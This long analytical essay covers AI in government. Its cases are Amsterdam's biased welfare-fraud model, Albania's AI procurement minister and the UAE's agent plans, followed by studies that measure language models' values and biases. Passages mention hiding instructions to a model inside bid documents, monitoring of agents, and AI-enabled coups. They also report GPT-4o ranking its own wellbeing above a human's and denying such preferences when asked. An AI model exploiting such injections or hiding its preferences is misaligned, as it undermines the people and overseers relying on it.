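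Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first look at applications. The city wanted it to flag fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

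The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two problems with those records. The city admitted that its way of labelling applications left room for subjective interpretation. More than half of the training files were also labelled "investigation-worthy", though caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of the people on welfare.

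The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of software that learns a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56.

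### Choosing a fairness measure

Amsterdam's officials then had to define fairness. The table, based on figures from Lighthouse Reports, shows how the first version of the model performed on four measures. A flag is "wrong" if the application didn't warrant an investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
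| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who didn't warrant an investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. As with COMPAS, no adjustment could equalise all four measures as long as the groups differed in how often an investigation was warranted. The city chose the third measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across the groups. It rejected the second because it considered it too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

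The choice is defensible, but it protects people less than it seems to. Let *p* be the share of a group whose applications do warrant an investigation. Then

share wrongly flagged = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 13.7 percent, the model would have passed the city's test. But the false positive rate would still have been about 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 percent for Dutch ones. Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch people would have been about a third more likely than Dutch people to face investigators.

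### The first test and the repair

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality.

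The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a tool. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, this version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To repair the model, the developers changed the weights of the training files. Among files labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among files with the opposite label. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the training data. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20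 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

The repair worsened bias on other measures. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Parents who cared for children full-time had already been more likely than other people to get a wrong flag, and that gap, which the city had not checked for, grew as well. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such discrimination would be hard to detect.

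### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the national register of algorithms, stresses that the model only gave advice. One enforcement employee checked each flag, another investigated if necessary, and a third official made the decision.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Some of this may have been chance, because there were so few applications. But the caseworkers' own bias ran in the same direction, and city staff judged whether a flag was wrong in every test, so their opinions could have influenced the measured bias as well as the training data.

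The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. If the scores had been well calibrated, a threshold of 0.56 would have meant that the city considered a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as missing a warranted one. But a model trained on files of which half are suspect will overestimate the risk for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias.

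It is uncertain how the model compared with caseworkers during the pilot, because two accounts conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with no human decisions on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time.

Members of the project team wanted another year or so to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but in September 2025 the entry still contained claims from before the pilot that the model treated almost all groups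 more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff.

### What welfare recipients objected to

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. Its members got the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but after six months they stopped taking part. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate.

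The council objected to the purpose of the tool, and a bias test can't resolve that objection. A model with identical error rates for every group could still be used to investigate people who should be left alone. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was too much emotion in the group and its members feared another scandal, but this undersells their argument. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said the council had always regarded the caseworkers as discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in a recipient's life, and officials' distrust.

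Amsterdam's benefit recipients are not unusual in rejecting AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI and did not overcome their basic rejection of it. Elected politicians also had little control over the pilot's purpose. Amsterdam's city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

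### Did the testing work, or was the aim wrong?

One reading of Smart Check is that the city tested a risky tool on a small scale, found that it failed and withdrew it before it could harm many people. The national agency's model, by contrast, selected more than 80,000 people and used nationality for years. Amsterdam also disclosed its model and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from handing over. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that after withdrawing the tool, the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

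De Zwart concludes instead that the city used every tool that the responsible-AI field recommends and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Hilde Weerts, who studies the limits of fairness methods, suggests more mildly in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud than to detect it.

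The two readings are compatible, since a good test can lead a city to drop a bad idea. Berkers and Chen have the better case on bias, because the biased caseworkers are still in place, while the council has the better case on the tool's purpose. But scrapping the tool did not give council members what they wanted either, as officials still search applications for errors and investigate people who made none. Amsterdam could choose the fairness measure, the variables and the threshold, but according to a city spokesperson, national welfare law creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish, which leaves the city little room to choose a different aim. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

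## Albania's AI minister and the Emirates' plan for AI agents

Amsterdam tested its model before relying on it, but the governments of Albania and the United Arab Emirates each announced a large transfer of government work to AI before having a system that could do the work.

### A minister without relatives

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI assistant, Diella. Diella, which has the face and voice of an actress, became minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building works. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid for a public contract independently and objectively. Rama promised that public tenders, in which firms bid for these contracts, would be "100% free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union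 in 2030, and the EU wants it to deal with corruption first.

Rama justifies the appointment by pointing to family ties in Albania, which he calls "a country of cousins" where everybody knows somebody. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*, he argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. The government showed parliament a video in which the avatar claimed to have no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to.

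This argument has some merit. Favouring well-connected firms is a form of bias, though one an official may be paid for. Bribes and threats don't work on the software itself, because it doesn't want money or fear harm to its family.

The argument is strongest for the work that Diella already does. *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal, and that by the time of the appointment officials credited it with helping to issue about 36,600 documents. *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of New York Times reporting, explains that Albanians used to bribe officials to get papers or appointments quickly. If a program issues the paper straight away, nobody can charge for speed. The rule is also simple, since an applicant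 is either entitled to a certificate or isn't.

Choosing who builds a motorway is much harder, and Diella doesn't seem to have made any decision of that kind. Rama said that procurement decisions would pass from the ministries to the software step by step. Almost a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its role in tenders as a future one. According to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the government aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027. Diella therefore has no record in tenders to compare with that of human officials.

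It was never clear how much Diella was supposed to decide. Rama also said that his government was not delegating final decisions to it. In El País, Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, describes its job as detecting irregularities among bidders and checking whether they qualify, which is a much narrower role than awarding every contract. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister helped with a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

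### The case against the heads of the agency

In December 2025, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, put the director and deputy director of AKSHI under house arrest. AKSHI is the national agency that built Diella and runs the state's digital infrastructure. The prosecutors accuse the two of rigging the agency's tenders in favour of a criminal group. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that eight people are accused in all and that the alleged methods included violence and hostage-taking.

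One competitor, the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe, had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. In August 2025, a month before Rama introduced the new minister, men with a police siren on their car seized him. Meçe says they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. The prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tender scheme organised the kidnapping. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the alleged bribes included wine boxes full of cash and that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

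These are allegations, and as of August 2026 no court had convicted any of the accused. In September, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) described the agency as still under investigation. The tenders in question don't include Diella's own development. Alfapress' *New York Times* reports that Hoxhaj also credits the government with not interfering in the investigation.

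SPAK also accuses a more senior official, former deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister Belinda Balluku, of violating equal treatment in public tenders. In February 2026, the Constitutional Court barred her from carrying out her duties, a ruling that Rama criticised. The public contracts at issue are worth €400 million, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026). No verdict had been reached by mid-November.

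### Where a tender can still be steered

An AI system that nobody can bribe will apply the same rules to every bid, even if an official has skewed those rules to favour one firm. Rama's point about cousins is a reason to expect AI to apply the rules impartially, but not a reason to expect its objective to be fair, because somebody still decides what the state wants to buy, how much it will pay and what makes one bid better than another.

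Suppose a ministry wants a new computer system and scores each bid as

score = *w* × (lowest price / price of this bid) + (1 − *w*) × quality,

where *w* is the weight on price and quality runs from 0 to 1. Firm A bids €8 million and its quality is 0.70. Firm B bids €10 million and its quality is 0.85. If price counts for half of the score, A wins by 0.850 to 0.825. If price counts for 40 percent, B wins by 0.830 to 0.820. The winner changes when *w* is 3/7, or about 43 percent. An official who has a rough idea of what the two firms will offer can pick the winner by picking the weight, and either weight would look perfectly reasonable in the tender documents.

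The official can also influence the result through the price ceiling. A ceiling of €9 million excludes firm B before anyone reads its bid, while a ceiling of €15 million lets a firm that expects no competition charge nearly twice what firm A asked. The official can also use the specifications to influence the result less visibly, for example by requiring a certificate that only firm B holds.

Rama wants the software to assemble a virtual file on every business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect papers for each bid. But a false tax debt in those registers could disqualify a good bidder, and a missing conviction could let a bad one qualify. Erjon Curraj, a digital transformation specialist quoted in 24 Orë, thinks the main question is who controls the data and guarantees its integrity.

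Access to the system may be worth more than any of this. Someone who can read the bids before the deadline can tell a friend what to offer, and someone who can edit the software's instructions can change the result without altering a bid. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* warned at the time of the appointment that the system was open to manipulation. If a language model reads the bids, even a bidder without access could try hiding instructions to the model in its documents. Neither a human nor an AI evaluator can score a bid from a competitor who was scared out of submitting one.

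The government's plans have since given the software a smaller role in decisions and more to check. In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement model in which a central body plans and runs purchases for the ministries. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step, but people will make the decisions. Diella is to supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Rama said work on building the new electronic system was only now ready to start.

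This design is better than the one promised in 2025. A program that compares a tender with thousands of earlier ones could warn that only one firm meets the specifications, or that the ceiling is far above the usual price. An evaluator that sees only the finished bids could not. But the final decision returns to officials, who may have relatives to favour. How much the warnings help will depend on whether officials who override them have to give reasons that outsiders can read, and on who decides what triggers a warning. AKSHI, which is to run the system, is under the prime minister's authority, Tirana Times notes. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, fears a black box that centralises power when it should be exposing abuses. With a single purchasing body, anyone who wants to rig tenders also has fewer people to corrupt.

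By Rama's figures, procurement procedures without competition fell from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. Officials using ordinary rules achieved this improvement without AI, before Diella had reviewed any bids. The figure is of little use, though, for judging the kind of rigging that SPAK alleges, in which a favoured firm wins a tender that looks competitive on paper.

### Half a government in two years

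The Emirates' plan is much bigger than Albania's and relies on AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps towards a goal. While a chatbot can explain how to apply for a work permit, an agent might read the application, check it against several registers, issue the permit and update the file. On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Emirates' prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that 50 percent of government sectors and services would move to such agents within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) by the state news agency, WAM. He called AI the government's "executive partner" and said that ministers would be assessed partly on how quickly they adopted it.

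Officials also say that people remain in charge. Sheikh Mohammed said that people come first, and WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) describes a framework in which each minister leads their ministry's team for the project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's executive committee, said in WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) that AI doesn't replace people but frees their time. He compared an agent to an extra team member who carries out tasks "exactly the way you want them done".

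The wording of the target has changed since April. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of government operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the technology "assistive". That could mean that AI helps officials make decisions instead of making them itself. On the loosest reading, a ministry could get most of the way to the target by adding a chatbot to half its forms. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at a finance company, says that 50 percent is achievable if AI-assisted services count, but that problems of trust and accountability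 still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 percent. An office that gets 80 of every 100 files right can't become 90 percent more accurate, because it would then have to get 152 of 100 right. Perhaps the Cabinet means 90 percent fewer errors, which would reduce the wrong files from 20 to 2, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an error.

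By late November 2026, much of the plan had not yet been carried out. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) says that the first phase went into building skills, surveying services and setting priorities. Some systems are already working, and officials showed some early agents at a government retreat in May, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, an article on a small technology site, lists the tasks of the first four agents and some of the companies involved. The table compares the plans with what officials and journalists had reported by the end of November.

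| Part of the plan | Aim | Reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Half of government operations, services and procedures | AI agents support them by about April 2028 | Ministries had submitted projects for the next phase by September 2026 |
| First federal agents | Procurement, tax auditing, customer service, technical support | Launched in May 2026 |
| Assistants at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs | Help staff with their work | About 140 in operation in May 2026 |
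| Cabinet AI Advisor | 32 assistants analyse policies and make recommendations to ministers | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents | At least 90 percent of agents run on secure government infrastructure | Approved in November 2026, with 17 partners including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud |
| Mira, an assistant for the public | All government services by the end of 2027 | Rollout starts in March 2027 |

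The announcements give no error rates for the agents or for the officials who did the same work before. It is also unclear how many cases the agents decide on their own. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that FedAI is expected to manage government processes with "little human intervention", which could include tasks as different as sorting mail and refusing a visa.

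It is easier to establish who controls the objective. The Emirates' Cabinet sets the targets, and The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the Cabinet AI Advisor will weigh proposals against national priorities, which are the leadership's priorities. The companies that supply the models also have some control over the objective. Voters have hardly any, because they can't remove the people who set it. The Emirates are a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, and their partly elected Federal National Council only advises.

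Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the Emirates' plan reckless. They write that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's mistake can affect thousands before anybody notices. They blame their main historical example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, on a self-learning system, but officials and judges caused much of the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports their argument better. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to pursue 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts, and a royal commission later found it neither fair nor legal. They also object that a government that rates its ministries on speed of adoption is using "a vendor's metric". That criticism is hard to answer, because a minister who delays an unsafe agent would score worse than one who launches it.

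### Officials who can refuse

AI agents could be dangerous even if they never made a mistake. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard the streets and clerks to send out the orders. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and a president who expects that may never give the order. AI that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. If its makers had built it to obey the country's leader, that leader would gain power that no earlier ruler had.

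The three researchers are mainly worried about coups, but the reasoning also applies to smaller abuses, such as an order to audit the donors of an opposition party. Suppose the order needs the help of *n* officials, and each of them, independently, has a probability *q* of refusing or leaking. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With 50 officials and a 5 percent chance each, the order goes through quietly about 8 percent of the time. If agents that always obey take over 45 of the 50 jobs, the figure rises to 77 percent, because only five officials remain, each with the same 5 percent chance as before. Al Gergawi praised agents by comparing one to a colleague who does tasks exactly as its boss wants, but that obedience is what raises the figure.

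Officials are not independent of one another, because both fear and courage spread through an office. They also often obey. The Dutch benefits scandal happened even though human officials were involved throughout. The power to refuse is a weak safeguard if hardly anyone uses it. In Albania, the check came from prosecutors who had the legal authority to investigate people close to the prime minister and did not have to rely on a clerk's courage. But prosecutors still need witnesses and documents, which often come from insiders.

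Defenders of the agents can reply that officials obstruct good governments as well as bad ones. Kentucky's judges, for example, drifted back to their old habits after the state's bail reform. A clerk who won't carry out an unlawful order and a clerk who won't register a marriage she disapproves of are using the same power, and voters chose neither of them. A party that wins an election on a promise to raise benefits shouldn't need the benefits office's approval to do it. This argument is much stronger for an elected government than for the Emirates, where it supports letting unelected rulers get their way faster.

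Both sides could accept a system that carries out any lawful policy promptly and refuses unlawful orders whoever gives them. An elected government would lose no power it was entitled to. For the extreme case of a coup, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules that stop AI systems from helping, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several independent bodies instead of one. For everyday administration, the government could publish the agents' standing instructions and require a body outside the executive, such as a parliamentary committee, to approve any changes. The agents could send a record of every instruction they receive to an auditor whom ministers can't dismiss. An official could still have to sign any decision that takes away somebody's liberty or income, with legal protection if they refuse and report it.

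These safeguards would be difficult to put in place. Lawyers disagree about what is lawful, and software will sometimes refuse a proper order or carry out an improper one, so a court would have to settle disputes quickly. Publishing the instructions for fraud checks could help fraudsters. The biggest difficulty is that the people who have to adopt the safeguards are usually the people they would restrain.

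The Emirates do plan some supervision. Faisal describes an Agent Control Tower, in which AI systems and human reviewers continuously audit the agents to catch any that drift into bad decisions. If the reviewers answer to the Cabinet, they can report an agent that departs from the Cabinet's instructions, but they are in no position to object to the instructions themselves.

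## Language models as judges and advisers: measuring values nobody wrote down

AI agents like those the Emirates plan to use usually have a language model at their core, and nobody can look up a language model's objective. Allegheny County knew that its score predicted removals from home and could debate whether that was the right outcome to predict, but the builders of a language model never choose a single outcome like that.

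A language model's leanings come from its training. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage specifies how much a missing document should count against an asylum seeker. If the model leans one way on that question, it does so because of how millions of people have written about refugees and what the raters happened to like. Developers also write rules for their models' conduct, but no set of rules covers every question a benefits office might ask.

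Anyone who wants to know a model's leanings therefore has to measure them. The model's own explanations are of limited use. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner said that AI systems give plausible legal reasons for their decisions, but that it isn't clear whether those reasons produce the decisions. This already matters in practice, because surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity.

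### The same appeal for judges, students and GPT-4o

Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran gave a language model a test that human judges had already taken. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had asked US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which made no legal difference, and the lower court's decision either agreed with a precedent (an earlier ruling on a similar question) or didn't. Each judge decided only one of the four resulting versions.

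The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, though law professors had expected it to matter more than the defendant's character. The judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. In their written reasons, they discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 elite American law students, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

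In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its decisions followed the students' pattern. To get decisions more like the judges', the researchers reworded their instructions, asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy, but none of this worked. Even answers that acknowledged the sympathetic facts dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude, another language model, wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

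Posner suspects that models learn the "official story" of the law because they train on published opinions. That would fit the earlier experiment. If a defendant's character sways judges but they never write this down, a model trained on their opinions will learn only their stated reasons.

Lawyers disagree about which behaviour is better, and the paper sides with the judges. In a legal magazine in August 2025, Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, quoted its claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", since judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. The paper also argues that GPT-4o decided much as students do, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must rank the model below the professionals.

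The second argument is weak because it assumes that whatever separates experienced judges from students in this test helps make them better judges, when it may be a bad habit. The first argument is stronger, but a judge who is lenient towards defendants she likes is harsher, by comparison, towards those she doesn't, and whom she likes may depend on accent or nationality. Norton takes a stricter view of her own job. She says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she will do so reluctantly, though she might urge the higher court to reconsider. More data can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a judge's job is. A ministry that replaced a human panel with GPT-4o would be choosing strict rule-following, even if no one there had considered it.

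The human results in this comparison are also less certain than they look, because with 31 judges, a gap of 45 points amounts to about seven people. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 299 judges in seven countries, which again found no effect of precedent. Experiments have therefore repeatedly found judges indifferent to precedent, but at least one later test did not reproduce the effect of sympathy.

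Posner said in his lecture that AI models showed the same pattern in further experiments. In one, about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, human judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. But these experiments measure only the influences that researchers think to vary. A model unaffected by a sympathetic portrayal of a defendant could still treat defendants differently by race.

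### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, searched much more widely. They borrowed from economics the idea of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that a person prefers the outcome with the higher number. The team, led by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times, and then again with the options swapped.

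For each pair, this gives the share of answers that favoured one outcome, *x*, over the other, *y*. The researchers then looked for utilities that would reproduce those shares. They treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*², so that

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] ),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. Software adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible, and the researchers then test the result on comparisons they held back.

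A utility function can fit a model's answers well only if those answers are coherent. If a model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, its choices have no consistent ranking. Choosing by coin flip would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that cycles became rarer as models got larger, falling below 1 percent in the largest. Utility functions also fitted the larger models' answers better.

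The researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Coherent preferences alone don't establish this, since ranking options alphabetically would also be coherent. Better evidence comes from open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, so the rankings predict some of these answers. The study didn't ask the models to decide a benefit claim or a visa application.

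Its most alarming results are "exchange rates" between human lives. The researchers compared outcomes that involved different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives. Finding the numbers at which two countries' curves give the same utility yields the exchange rate. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Chinese lives came out above American ones and below Pakistani ones. In other comparisons, about 10 Christian lives equalled 1 atheist life, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

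A ratio of 10 to 1 may come from a mild prejudice between countries combined with a weak response to the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*). A rate of 10 means that changing the country shifts the answers as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. Suppose a model responds only weakly to numbers, with *a* = 0.2, and the variances add up to 1. A tenfold exchange rate then requires a *d* of only 0.46. The model would choose to save Japanese people over the same number of Americans 68 percent of the time, but it would also choose to save 100 Japanese people over 10 only 68 percent of the time. Its weak response to numbers would be at least as worrying as its preference between countries, and the exchange rate alone can't show how much each contributes.

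### How the wording changes the answer

Language models often react to features of a question that should make no difference. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which models judging in other settings, such as academic peer review, were swayed by the order of the options, the length of an answer and appeals to authority. Jonathan Choi, an American law professor, asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each worded 2,000 ways, and the answers varied with the wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' answers to tests of values were highly unstable across formats, and that small changes in method could change a study's conclusions.

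Mazeika and colleagues anticipated some of this. They repeated their questions for GPT-4o and a smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. The fitted utilities were strongly correlated across these variations, which is reassuring about the broad ranking. But the 500 outcomes range from getting a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any wording will put those two in the same order. The correlation over the whole list could be high even if close comparisons, such as the one between Japanese and American lives, changed a lot.

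The order of the options mattered in close comparisons. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to choose A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split and makes the utility functions fit much better, which supports this interpretation. But a housing officer who asks a model which of two families is in greater need will probably ask only once. If the model has no firm preference, the order in which the officer lists the families may decide who gets the flat.

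The person who words the question therefore partly controls the objective. Some American judges hope that language models can make the law more objective by supplying evidence of what ordinary words mean. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer didn't decide the case. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen) calls the promise of such methods false. A judge who tries three wordings and cites the most helpful answer has made a subjective choice that looks like a measurement.

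### Audits of files and verdicts

Testing models on real case files is closer to an office's work than asking them to choose between kayaks and asteroids. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London council, copied each record with the person's sex changed, and had language models summarise both versions. The emails from Greg Walsh and DeShawn Jackson used the same method. Summaries by Google's Gemma included more about men's health problems and more often understated women's needs. Those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference by sex on any of his measures.

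Councils allocate care according to need, so a social worker who reads only the summary could offer a woman less help than a man with an identical file. The worker would still make the decision, but would have no reason to override anything. Both models date from 2024, and Rickman compared them with older software, not with social workers' own summaries. A council could learn from his results that the model it buys matters, but not whether either model is fairer than its staff.

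Courtroom experiments have produced more mixed results than *Judge AI* did. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 recent models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Wu varied the defendants' backgrounds, how emotionally they spoke in court, and each simulated juror's assigned political ideology. The simulated jurors sometimes treated emotional statements as signs of guilt or inconsistency. Their assigned ideology strongly affected how severe their verdicts were, whereas every attempt to make GPT-4o a more sympathetic appeal judge had failed. A court that tested a model in one role would therefore know little about how it behaves in another.

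*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) directly compared sentences given by models and judges. It used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark because nobody knows the correct one. Every model's sentences were closer to that average than the judges' own were, and the study suggests that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately than people.

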